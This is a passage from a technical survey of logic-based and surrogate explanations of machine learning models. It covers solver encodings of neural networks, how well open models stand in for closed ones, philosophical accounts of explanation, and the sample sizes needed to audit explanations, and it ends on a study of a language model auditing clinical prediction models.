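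Anchors took about a second or less per image, but only 25% of its explanations were sufficient for digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for the photographs. SIS, which also relies on sampling, produced sufficient explanations at most 22% of the time on any of the three. As in the earlier tests of Anchors, a single exception, however rare, was enough for an explanation to fail. These exceptions are harder to dismiss as impossible inputs, though, because each differs from a real image by an amount most people would not notice.

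### Rules learned from queries

Merging neurons requires access to the network's weights. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* describes a method that only needs to query the model, but its guarantee is weaker.

The explanation is an if-then rule with at most k conditions, all true of the instance. The rule predicts f's answer for the instance whenever the conditions hold, and the opposite answer otherwise, so it is a very small surrogate for f. A constraint solver searches for the rule that makes the fewest errors on a set of sampled inputs. It has a yes-or-no variable for each feature, showing whether the rule uses it, and another for each sampled input, showing whether the rule gets it wrong.

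Let L be the smallest share of inputs that any permitted rule gets wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule gets at most L + ε wrong if the number m of sampled inputs satisfies

m ≥ (2/ε²) × (k ln d + ln(2/δ))

where d is the number of features. For 60 features, five conditions, a margin ε of five percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 19,300 queries. The number grows only with the logarithm of d, so doubling the number of features adds less than 3,000. It grows much faster as the margin shrinks, since halving ε takes four times as many queries.

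This bound covers the rule's errors on all inputs, but the user wants to know how often the prediction changes among inputs that satisfy the conditions. By the paper's main theorem, this rate, averaged over instances, is also at most L + ε. According to the paper, the bound can fail for individual instances because errors can cluster in the region a rule covers.

The proof for the average also seems to have a gap. Suppose a bank refuses 10% of applicants and k is zero, so the rule has no conditions. For an approved applicant, the rule is "approve everyone", which is wrong for 10% of people. For a refused applicant, it is "refuse everyone", which is wrong for 90%. Averaged over all applicants, the share of exceptions is 18%, but the theorem puts it at no more than 10% plus the margin. The proof assumes that the rule gives the right answer for every applicant in the average, although this was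 certain for only one. Allowing for the applicants it gets wrong doubles the bound, to 20% plus twice the margin in this example.

The experiments used neural networks trained on 25 data sets, with up to five conditions per rule and 1,000 samples. The solver's rules had a lower average share of exceptions than Anchors' rules on every data set, and the share was below 20% on 20 of them. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, it was 9%, compared with 59% for Anchors. But on a data set about tumours, the solver's rules failed 66% of the time, probably because no short rule could describe the network.

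There are several reasons not to read too much into the comparison:

- On 16 of the 25 data sets, the average search took about 60 seconds, which was the time limit. The solver then returned the best rule it had found, whereas the guarantee assumes the best rule there is.
- By the formula, 1,000 samples and 60 features give a margin of about 22 percentage points, which is too wide to be of much use.
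- Anchors sometimes returned a rule for a different class from the one f had predicted. This alone could produce a very high error.
- The test inputs were random strings of yes-or-no values, although the features came from sorting each attribute into three bins. With four numeric attributes, only about 2% of such strings put every attribute in exactly one bin.

### Surrogates that match the model everywhere

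If a surrogate g gives the same output as the model f on every input, the two have the same sufficient reasons and counterfactuals, including the minimal ones. ASTERYX's fitted forests did not match the models they approximated on every input.

Some models have an exact but smaller copy. In a forest of three trees, for example, two might refuse anyone with a late payment and approve everyone else. These two always outvote the third, so either one alone gives the same answers as the forest. Redundancy in a real ensemble is harder to see, but a solver can search for it.

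Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, survey methods of this kind. One rebuilds an ensemble as a "born-again" tree that makes the same prediction on every input. Another, by Emine and colleagues, keeps some of the ensemble's trees and reweights them so that they still predict the same class as the original ensemble on every input. There are too many inputs to write down a condition for each, so the method starts with a few. It finds weights that meet those conditions, searches for an input on which the old and new ensembles disagree, adds a condition for that input, and repeats until no such input exists.

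This search answers the equivalence query that Blum and colleagues had to replace with random tests. A solver can answer that query for an ensemble because it is given all the trees.

An exact copy may still be too large to help. Vidal and Ferry note that a decision tree can need exponentially many leaves to express a counting condition, and a majority vote is such a condition. Two methods from 2026 therefore require the smaller ensemble to agree with the original on only some inputs. One requires agreement on inputs that resemble the data, and the other only on those inputs where the original is also confident. Both allow more compression, but a reason deduced from the smaller ensemble may not hold for the original outside the region where agreement is required. To keep the guarantee, the explainer would have to add that region to the solver's formula as a constraint and tell the user about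 it.

### Encoding the network itself

With the weights, the explainer can also leave out the surrogate and reason about f directly. In many networks, each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum s of its inputs and outputs s if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, describe the output y using a variable b that is either 0 or 1:

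y ≥ s, y ≥ 0, y ≤ s − l(1 − b), y ≤ ub

Here l and u are the lowest and highest values that s can take. If b is 1, the first and third conditions force y to equal s. If b is 0, the second and fourth force y to be 0. Conditions like these for every neuron describe the whole network exactly, so a solver can drop features one at a time and prove each time that the prediction stays the same. But every neuron adds a two-way choice, and in the worst case the solver has to consider all the combinations.

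Gomes and colleagues avoid some of this work by computing intervals first. In their example, the hidden sums are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The first output adds the two hidden values, and the second subtracts them. The instance has x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, and the network predicts the first class. If x₂ can vary from 0.2 to 0.5, the first score lies between 1.1 and 1.7 and the second between 0.4 and 1.0. These intervals do not overlap, so x₂ can be left out of the explanation without calling the solver. If x₁ varies instead, the intervals overlap and the solver has to check. x₁ must stay in the explanation, because the two scores are equal when x₁ is 0.2 or less.

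For 20 digit images and a network with six layers of eight neurons, this cut the total time from 9,171 seconds to 2,513. On some of the smallest networks, the extra step took more time than it saved. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) instead divides the range of a feature into parts and simplifies the network separately for each part. This reduced the time by up to 40% for deeper networks but often increased it for small ones.

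Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, handle deeper networks by removing many of the two-way choices. They fix chosen neurons as on or off, matching their state for the instance, and add that state to the explanation as a condition. For example, a neuron with the sum 2x₁ + x₃ is on for the instance (1, 1, 3). The solver then treats its output as equal to the sum, and the explanation includes the condition 2x₁ + x₃ > 0.

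The tests used image networks with up to 14 layers of 50 neurons. With time limits of 5 to 15 minutes, the direct encoding never finished on networks with more than four layers. The new versions often did, though they sometimes timed out on deeper networks. On small networks that predicted the risk of a heart attack, the explanations with every neuron fixed always covered at least as many inputs as those from the same solver with none fixed, even though the extra conditions might be expected to make them narrower.

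The drawback is that the result is hard to read. It is a formula that may relate many features to each other, rather than a list of facts about the instance, and it can take up megabytes. A user would need another tool to learn anything from it.

Earlier exact methods could explain networks with a few tens of units. The largest fully connected networks in these newer experiments were as follows:

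| Work | Largest networks | What may change outside the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gomes and colleagues | 8 layers of 12 neurons | other features, over their whole range |
| Kolárik and colleagues, main tests | 14 layers of 50 neurons | anything that satisfies the formula |
| Bassan and colleagues | 7 hidden layers of 200 neurons | other features, by at most 0.01 |

Bassan and colleagues also explained larger networks with convolutional layers. Exact methods have gone from networks with tens of neurons to networks with more than a thousand, but the guarantee is narrowest for the largest ones. The tools that prove statements about networks still cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

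Better solvers will help, but the problem itself is hard. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews the known results. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a single decision tree, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. The task is harder still for a neural network. A minimal reason, from which no fact can be dropped, is easy to find for a tree, but finding one becomes NP-hard if the reason may have exceptions.

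When a rule has exceptions, adding a true fact can make a reason less reliable. In the loan example, the bank refuses 62.5% of the possible applicants with a late payment, but only 50% of those who also own a home, as our applicant does. With a threshold of 60%, "late payment" passes and "late payment and owns a home" fails. So when an algorithm drops one fact at a time, a set's failure doesn't guarantee that its subsets will fail too.

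### What queries cannot prove

An explainer that can only query the model cannot match the guarantee of these exact methods, however well it samples. Suppose it draws a thousand applicants at random from those who satisfy a reason, and the bank refuses all of them. An exception rate above 0.3% is then unlikely, but only among applicants drawn from the same distribution, and there may still be exceptions among those it did not query. A solver with access to the model's weights could rule out any exception if the model is small enough to analyse.

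## Matching the model's outputs without matching its process

A solver with access to a model's weights may prove that a reason has no exceptions, but the proof only concerns which outputs follow from which inputs. Vidal and Ferry likewise define "faithful" by outputs, calling a surrogate method faithful if its surrogate g gives the same output as the model on every input in the domain of interest. Such a surrogate, like the equivalent trees mentioned above, has an output fidelity of 100%. Every reason deduced from it is valid, but it may reach its outputs by different steps than the model does.

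### Two circuits for one decision

Suppose again that a bank approves applicants who have a steady job (x₁) and also have savings (x₂) or own a home (x₃). Two different circuits could make this decision:

Circuit 1: a = x₂ or x₃; output = x₁ and a

Circuit 2: b = x₁ and x₂; c = x₁ and x₃; output = b or c

| Job | Savings | Home | a | b | c | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |
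| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |

The circuits agree on all eight applicants, so they have the same sufficient reasons and the same counterfactuals. Queries alone can't tell them apart, as with the bank's points and the table of stored answers. A method that relies on queries therefore has no basis for explaining the two circuits differently. If its explanation is that the bank first checks whether the applicant has any assets, that is true of circuit 1 but not of circuit 2.

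Someone with access to the intermediate steps can tell the circuits apart. For the applicant who has all three, forcing a to 0 in circuit 1 turns the approval into a refusal, but forcing b to 0 in circuit 2 leaves the approval unchanged because c is still 1. The difference would matter to an engineer who had to stop savings from counting, because switching off b in circuit 2 does that, while switching off a in circuit 1 would make the bank refuse everybody.

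Explainers can test concepts decoded from a network's activations by changing a value and seeing whether the output changes. Circuit 2 also complicates this test, because changing b doesn't change the output for this applicant, even though the circuit relies on b for everyone who has a job and savings but no home.

### Several explanations for the same answers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a general account of this problem. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They ran a standard analysis without correcting for the large number of comparisons, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

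Methods for interpreting neural networks can similarly find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. In one of the paper's experiments, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT better than chance. But the result at each layer was statistically indistinguishable from the results for 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

Comparisons with random networks remove some false discoveries. The paper regards it as a deeper problem that several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well. It treats an explanation as a surrogate that answers a chosen set of causal questions. Some questions are only about outputs, such as "what does the model answer for this input?". Others are about interventions, such as "what would it answer if this neuron were forced to 1?". A researcher has to choose a distribution μ over questions, a class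 of permitted explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = the average of D(true answer to q, e's answer to q), with q drawn from μ

The task is *identifiable* if exactly one permitted explanation has the smallest error.

The paper's smallest example is a system with one input, which is either 0 or 1. Two components, here called left and right, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A permitted explanation keeps some of the components and fixes the others at 0.

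| Components kept | Right about every output? | Right if left is forced to 1? | Right if right is forced to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | no | no | no |
| left | yes | yes | no |
| right | yes | no | yes |
| both | yes | yes | yes |

Three explanations, "left", "right" and "both", answer questions about the model's outputs equally well. A preference for simplicity leaves "left" and "right", which are both incomplete. These two are symmetric, so no preference that treats the components alike can choose between them. Only "both" remains once the questions also cover what happens when each component is forced to 1.

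Adding more questions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit all the correct answers. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the pathways. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that tie, rather than only the one a method returns.

Sufficient reasons depend only on which output goes with which input, so enough queries to the model can in principle identify them, but no number of queries can identify the process that produces the outputs. A learner that permits only small trees may return a single best tree, but the tree is unique because of that restriction, and the model may not work like a tree at all.

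### Open language models as stand-ins for closed ones

Researchers who cannot look inside a closed language model often study an open one and hope that their findings carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how far they do. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, all older than today's leading models. They did not train any of these models to imitate another, whereas a logic surrogate is fitted to the model it explains.

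Their main test used BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. For each prompt, they calculated a model's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "true" minus that of "false". They then compared the models at three levels:

- *Prediction fidelity* is observational. It measures how closely one model's log-odds follow another's.
- *Attribution fidelity* is causal. The researchers remove one sentence from the prompt, record how much the log-odds change, and check whether the same sentences matter to both models.
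- *Mechanistic fidelity* is structural. It compares the models' internal states, such as how much attention they give to each part of the prompt.

The researchers also checked whether one model's internal states could predict another's attributions. They measured agreement by r², which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none. These are the medians over pairs of models:

| Comparison | Median r² |
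|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.718 |
| Effect of removing a sentence | 0.451 |
| Effect of removing a single word | 0.168 |
| Average attention | 0.904 |
| Size of the internal change after a removal | 0.843 |
| Direction of the internal change | 0.201 |
| One model's average attention against another's attributions | 0.002 |

The models paid attention to the same parts of the prompt, but this said almost nothing about which sentences affected their answers. Chlenski and colleagues explain the low agreement on attributions with a formula. Let Δz be the change in a model's final internal state after a removal, and v the direction that separates "true" from "false". The change in log-odds is

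Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos(Δz, v)

The size of the change, ‖Δz‖, was consistent across the models, but its direction relative to v varied. That direction determines whether the change favours "true" or "false".

Chlenski and colleagues also tested the models on sentence completion, logical inference and reading comprehension. Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons. They conclude that neither prediction fidelity nor mechanistic fidelity implies attribution fidelity.

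The gap between the first two rows arises partly because models that usually answer correctly have high log-odds on true statements and low log-odds on false ones, which raises r² even if the models agree on little else. Among true statements, the medians were 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. Among false ones, they were 0.407 and 0.429. On true statements that both models got right, attributions agreed much better than predictions did, with 0.559 against 0.214. Prediction fidelity is therefore a poor guide to attribution fidelity, and it is not always the higher of the two.

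Attributions also depend only on outputs, since anyone can measure them by deleting a sentence and querying the model again. Two models that gave the same log-odds for every possible prompt would have identical attributions, even if their internal steps differed. The low figures show that agreement on the original prompts did not extend to slightly shorter ones. A logic surrogate can likewise fit its neighbourhood well and fail just outside it.

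Some individual explanations did carry over from the surrogate to the model. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage had the most influence on GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, it identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a method that only counted shared words. On the other prompts it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts where it was a good surrogate.

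### What makes a model accurate

A surrogate can also miss what makes a model worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the true costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 and the surrogate 0.67, which was lower than the 0.78 reached by a linear model trained directly on the true costs.

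The surrogate unsurprisingly did worse than the ordinary linear model, since linear regression on the true costs already gives the best linear fit to the training data. More importantly, the network's advantage over the linear model comes from curves and interactions, which a linear surrogate cannot represent. These may explain little of the variation in the network's outputs and still account for its greater accuracy. A tree or a set of rules could represent some of them, but a high fidelity score would not show that it did.

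In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house prices, leaving out the areas with the highest and lowest incomes. The linear surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 on both the middle range and the highest incomes. It predicted prices less accurately than the network on the middle range, but more accurately on the highest incomes. The fidelity score could not show this reversal because it compares the surrogate with the network, not with the prices. This would not matter to an applicant who wants to know why the model refused them, but it matters to anyone who treats a surrogate's rules as knowledge about houses or medical costs.

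### When a derivation is not an explanation

Philosophers were arguing about whether a deduction can explain something long before anyone fitted a surrogate. In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed the deductive-nomological model, in which "nomological" means "involving laws". Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, describe it with an example:

- Condition: the sample of mercury was placed in hot water.
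- Condition: mercury is a metal.
- Law: all metals expand when heated.
- Conclusion: the sample of mercury expanded.

On this model of explanation, an explanation is a valid argument that derives the event from particular conditions and at least one universal law. A reason deduced from a surrogate has the same form. The conditions are that the applicant paid late and has a low income, the law is that g refuses everyone who meets both conditions, and the conclusion is that the applicant is refused.

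A well-known objection to treating deduction as explanation uses the example of a flagpole. One can deduce the length of the pole's shadow from its height, the position of the sun and the laws of optics. One can also deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow, using the same laws and position of the sun. Both arguments are valid, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is as tall as it is.

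A deduced reason can have the same defect. Suppose the bank charges a reminder fee to everyone who pays late and to nobody else. Its model adds points for the late payment and ignores the fee. A solver with the background knowledge that the two always go together can prove that "reminder fee and low income" guarantees a refusal. The reason is valid for every possible applicant, but it cites the fee in place of the late payment that the model uses. An explainer could discover this only by querying f about an impossible applicant, who has the fee but always paid on time.

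Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a real dispute of this kind. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race can match such a model fairly well. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

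Another objection to Hempel's model is about relevance. John Jones takes birth-control pills, and no man who takes them gets pregnant, so it follows that Jones will not get pregnant, even though the pills are irrelevant. Requiring sufficient reasons to be minimal does not fully solve this problem. The solver would drop the pills from a reason that included both facts, since being male is enough. But if the pill never failed, "takes the pill" would be a second minimal sufficient reason, and it would still not explain why Jones will not get pregnant.

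Wesley Salmon responded to these objections by requiring an explanation to cite causes or the mechanism that produced the event. For a black-box model, that amounts to process faithfulness. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) argues that a surrogate needs a formal link to the original model, such as a similarity of structure, before its explanations can count as explaining that model. The error bounds for merged networks provide such a link for the reasons behind a prediction, but not for the steps the model took to reach it. Páez's *Axe the X in XAI* goes further and denies that Hempel's model and its main rivals apply to deep neural networks as they would to any natural phenomenon.

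### Rudin's objection and the idealization reply

Rudin also has a more basic objection to surrogates. An explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model, making the original unnecessary. Any other surrogate must be wrong about some inputs. If it agrees with the model on 90% of inputs, a user who cannot tell which explanations belong to the other 10% has no reason to trust any.

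Rudin would rather call surrogates "summaries of predictions" and use readable models from the start. When the data has meaningful features, readable models are often nearly as accurate. In a project to predict New York City power grid failures, the algorithms that Rudin's group compared on a fixed data set differed by at most 1%. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

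The objection is convincing for a surrogate of the whole model. If someone finds a readable tree that matches a forest on every input, the bank might as well use the tree. The objection is weaker against a reason for one prediction, which can be perfectly accurate and still not replace the model, because it covers only some of the inputs. For example, the bank's model may make the same decision for every applicant with a late payment and low income, but nobody could use that reason to decide about an applicant who paid on time.

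In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), Páez defends surrogates by comparing them with the simplified models scientists use. Physicists, for instance, explain the behaviour of gases by imagining infinitely small molecules that never collide. Páez argues that surrogates, like these idealizations, offer an indirect path to understanding.

Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, keeps the comparison with simple scientific models but denies that surrogates are idealizations in either of the usual senses. Scientists use the first kind of idealization only until better mathematics or computers let them restore the missing detail. Restoring the detail in a surrogate would turn it into the model it was supposed to explain, which is close to Rudin's point. The second kind keeps only the true causes. Surrogates do not do this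 either, because many equally accurate surrogates may use different features.

Páez therefore calls surrogates "epistemic tools". In his view, people understand a model if they can use it successfully and work out what it would do in other cases, and a good surrogate helps them do both. Researchers can test whether a surrogate helps by studying users. In one study, people used a decision tree extracted from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. They answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. Such tests are not common. A survey of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations found that only 36 included user studies.

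A user study can show that people read the tree correctly, but whether their conclusions also hold for the forest depends on the tree's fidelity. Páez therefore requires a surrogate to approximate the model's performance reasonably well. The reply does not require the surrogate to follow the model's process, but it still depends on some of the evidence that Rudin finds lacking.

Páez also argues that explanations of single predictions do not give understanding by themselves. Trying out one input after another reveals only isolated correlations, so the user needs a surrogate of the whole model first. This is a fair criticism of methods like LIME, but it applies less to sufficient reasons, which cover every input that has the named facts.

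*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) similarly argues that post-hoc explanations can, under certain conditions, give people a grasp of the model as a whole, but not an understanding of why it behaves as it does.

### Agreement with every observation

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* requires a surrogate to match every recorded output of the model, but does not claim that the surrogate shows the model's "true reasoning". This requirement comes from constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory should be *empirically adequate*, meaning that it has to agree with everything anyone has observed but need not be true about things nobody can observe. When a new observation contradicts the surrogate, its maintainers must update it by a documented procedure.

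The paper's example is a neural network that sorts abalones, a kind of shellfish, into three age classes. For each observation, LIME selects up to three important features. The surrogate consists of boxes, each with a class and a range for every selected feature. If a new observation lies outside all the boxes for its features, the algorithm tries to stretch a box of the right class to include it, and creates a new box if that fails. If the observation lies in a box of the wrong class, the algorithm dissolves that box and reassigns its contents. After 187 updates, the surrogate matched the network on all 4,177 observations with only 20 boxes.

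This result is less impressive than it looks because some of the agreement may come from using the network's prediction to select the features. LIME selects them to explain the class that the network has already predicted. The 20 boxes use 16 different sets of features, so at least 12 sets have just one box, and therefore only one class. For those sets, the surrogate's class is settled as soon as LIME has selected the features.

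The paper acknowledges that several surrogates can match a model's outputs perfectly and still follow different internal logic. If they match only on the recorded inputs, they may also give different reasons, like the surrogate explainer of Amgoud and colleagues. To narrow the choice, the paper suggests recording more than the outputs, such as LIME's scores. These can rule out some surrogates, but they could not separate circuits 1 and 2, because LIME calculates its scores from outputs alone. Recorded activations could separate the two circuits, although a constructive empiricist would treat activations as further observations to match, not as a view of the true process.

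### Which uses depend on the process

According to Rudin, people want to understand a model mainly for high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting. A valid reason is often enough for someone affected by a decision, but repairing the model usually requires knowing how it works.

| Purpose | What the explanation must get right |
|---|---|
| Check whether certain facts guarantee a refusal | the model's output for every applicant with those facts |
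| Find a change that would lead to an approval | the model's output after the change |
| Test whether changing only a person's sex changes the decision | the model's output for both versions |
| Edit the model so that it stops using one fact | the process |
| Find out whether a network works out a person's sex from other facts | the process |
| Learn how a network solves a problem | the process |

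The steps inside the model don't matter for the first three purposes, but they do for the last three, so a surrogate fitted to outputs is unsuitable for those however well it fits. Páez concedes this for developers who want to intervene in a model's algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise says that anyone who aims to control a system must ask questions about interventions.

A reason proved for all inputs is enough to predict the model's output on any unfamiliar input the reason covers. If the surrogate has only been shown to agree with the model on familiar inputs, knowing the model's process may matter a great deal. For example, Adriaensen and Maene's transformers failed to compute parity on long sequences. Nothing in the extracted textbook machine indicated this, but someone who knew how the transformers computed parity might have predicted it.

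## Whether outsiders can check the explanations they are given

Outsiders could check whether certain facts guarantee a refusal from the model's outputs alone, but they usually see very few of them. The bank holds f and sends each applicant a letter with a decision and a reason. An applicant refused for "late payment and high debts" has nothing to compare that reason with. A consumer group could collect letters from many applicants and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many letters such a group might need.

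### Auditing with pooled decisions

They treat a local explanation as a region R around the instance, together with a simple classifier that should match f there. A deduced reason fits this description. Its region contains everyone who meets the named conditions, and its classifier predicts the same class for all of them. If z is a random customer, two quantities describe the explanation:

local loss = Pr[the simple classifier and f disagree on z | z in R]

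local mass = Pr[z in R]

The local loss of a deduced reason is the share of exceptions among the customers it covers. Its local mass is its coverage, measured over all of the provider's customers. The *locality* λ of an explanation method is the smallest local mass of any explanation it gives.

The auditor chooses a threshold γ, say 10%, at which a local loss becomes unacceptable. The auditor then receives a random sample of n customers, with the decision and explanation for each, and must estimate the share of all explanations whose local loss reaches γ. The auditor cannot submit invented customers.

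The auditor can test an explanation only on other customers in the sample to whom it applies. If an explanation applies to a quarter of all customers, the auditor can test it on about 250 people in a sample of 1,000. If it applies to one customer in a million, the person who received it is almost certainly the only one in the sample to whom it applies, and the decision about that person already agrees with the explanation, so it can't serve as a test.

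Combining weak evidence about many reasons doesn't always help. Suppose every reason from one bank has exceptions in 10% of cases, while at another bank half the reasons have no exceptions and the other half have them in 20% of cases. If a reason is bad when its exception rate is above 15%, none of the first bank's reasons are bad, but half of the second bank's are. With one test customer for each reason, the auditor finds an exception in 10% of tests at either bank, so even a million such tests would not be enough to tell the banks apart. With two test customers per reason, both are exceptions in 1% of pairs at the first bank and 2% at the second. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's proof extends this idea to pairs of situations that an auditor can't distinguish until some region contains many sampled customers.

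Let ε be the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances. For every auditor, there are a model and an explanation method for which the audit fails at least a third of the time if

n ≤ c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε, this limit is roughly proportional to 1/λ. In the other direction, a simple auditor can split the sample in two and test the explanations from one part on the customers in the other. Apart from constants and logarithms, this auditor succeeds with

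n = 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

ε₂ is the permitted error in the estimated share of bad explanations, and ε₁ is the permitted relative error in the threshold. For example, an audit might set the threshold at 10%, let explanations with a local loss between 5% and 15% count as either good or bad, and allow an error of five percentage points in the estimated share and a 5% chance of failure. With the constants from the proof, it would need about 134,000 + 40,600/λ customers. This is about 540,000 if every explanation covers at least a tenth of all customers, and about 41 million if some cover only one in a thousand. The constants are generous, so a real audit might need far fewer.

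The lower bound describes the worst case, and many models may be easier to audit. It also assumes a continuous feature, such as a patient's exact weight, so it does not apply to the sixteen loan applicants. But it holds even for explanations as simple as an anchor, which gives a range for each feature and a single predicted class.

### How small the regions are

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show how regions can shrink as the number of features d grows. In their example, the data lie on three spheres of almost equal radius, one inside another, and f gives the middle sphere a different class from the other two. They consider linear explanations that apply within a ball around an instance on the outer sphere. Any such explanation either gets at least a sixth of the data in its ball wrong or has a local mass of at most 3^(1−d).

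| Features | Largest local mass with a loss below 1/6 | Expected customers in the region, per million sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 12,346 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | 51 |
| 15 | 1 in 4.8 million | 0.2 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 0.0009 |

They chose this example because it is difficult, but they expect explanations of images to be extremely local too. They consider anchors auditable when the data has few features.

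How many cases a deduced reason covers depends more on the number of conditions in the reason than on the number of features in the model. Suppose each condition holds for half the customers, independently of the others. A reason with two conditions then covers a quarter of them, even if the model uses a thousand features. A reason with nine conditions, the average for the repaired anchors on the German credit data, covers one customer in 512. A reason that fixes 200 pixels may cover no other image in the sample.

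*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) supports the negative result for explanations that predict a single class. In its analysis, the necessary sample size depends on the largest number of customers such that none falls in another's region. This number is large when there are many small, separate regions. But if a bank explains every decision by a path in one tree with ten leaves, the number is at most ten, and a moderate sample is enough. Similarly, in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, the sufficient sample size grows in proportion to the number of distinct explanations. A provider that fits a new surrogate for every customer loses this advantage.

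### Auditors who choose their queries

An auditor who can query f doesn't have to wait for suitable customers, and can make up inputs that meet the reason's conditions. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, apply a standard bound to this kind of check. If τ is the true share of covered inputs that get the predicted class, and τ̂ is the share among n random ones, then:

Pr[|τ̂ − τ| ≥ Δ] ≤ 2 exp(−2Δ²n)

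For a margin Δ of five percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, 738 queries are enough, whatever the reason's coverage. A consumer group that relied on letters would need about 378,000 letters to find 738 customers who meet nine independent conditions. But the auditor needs to know which distribution to draw the inputs from.

Truthful explanations can also reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Yadav and colleagues consider an auditor who wants to know whether changing only one feature, such as a person's sex, ever changes the decision. For a linear model, one nearest counterfactual is enough to answer this, because the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary alters every feature the model uses and no others. For a decision tree of depth 15 on credit data, an auditor who saw the path behind each decision needed 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing.

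Sampling can expose false reasons if the provider gives true decisions, but no query can reveal a switch if the provider answers every query from a different model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied the information available to them. More queries and larger auditors helped most in estimating how differently a model treated two groups. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive for detecting a developer who reported the model's response to a different input.

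### A query-only audit of clinical models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone*, tested how much an auditor can find by queries when the provider answers honestly. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or dependency from 25 clinical variables. They then made three flawed copies of each, for a total of 32 models. Each copy had one planted flaw:

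- a group of patients whose risk the model underestimated,
- a known risk factor with its effect reversed, or
- a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could run code and query the model it was auditing, but could not see inside it. It audited each model three times without knowing which ones had flaws. In the 72 audits of flawed models, it found the planted flaw 69 times (96%) and listed it first in 68 of those. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the flaws found all 24, but they knew what kinds of flaw to look for. GPT-6 Astra also had a hint, because its instructions named the three kinds of problem to report.

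The auditor raised many false alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance, although they had expected at most 10% to fail. Most of the failed reports described real features of the model that were too small to pass, typically steps in tree-based models. But 15% of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. The auditor also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on models without a planted flaw.

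In each run, the language model also wrote a surrogate. These surrogates matched the audited models' log-odds (a logarithmic measure of risk) with a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a simpler surrogate that stood in for an analyst's work. The language model's surrogates are weighted sums with a median of 128 terms, not logical theories. A solver that handles arithmetic could in principle deduce reasons from them, but Liu and Yang did not try this.

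A good fit did not go with finding the flaws:

| Kind of model | Mean R² of the surrogates | Runs that found the flaw | Problems reported per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 15 of 18 | 1.5 |
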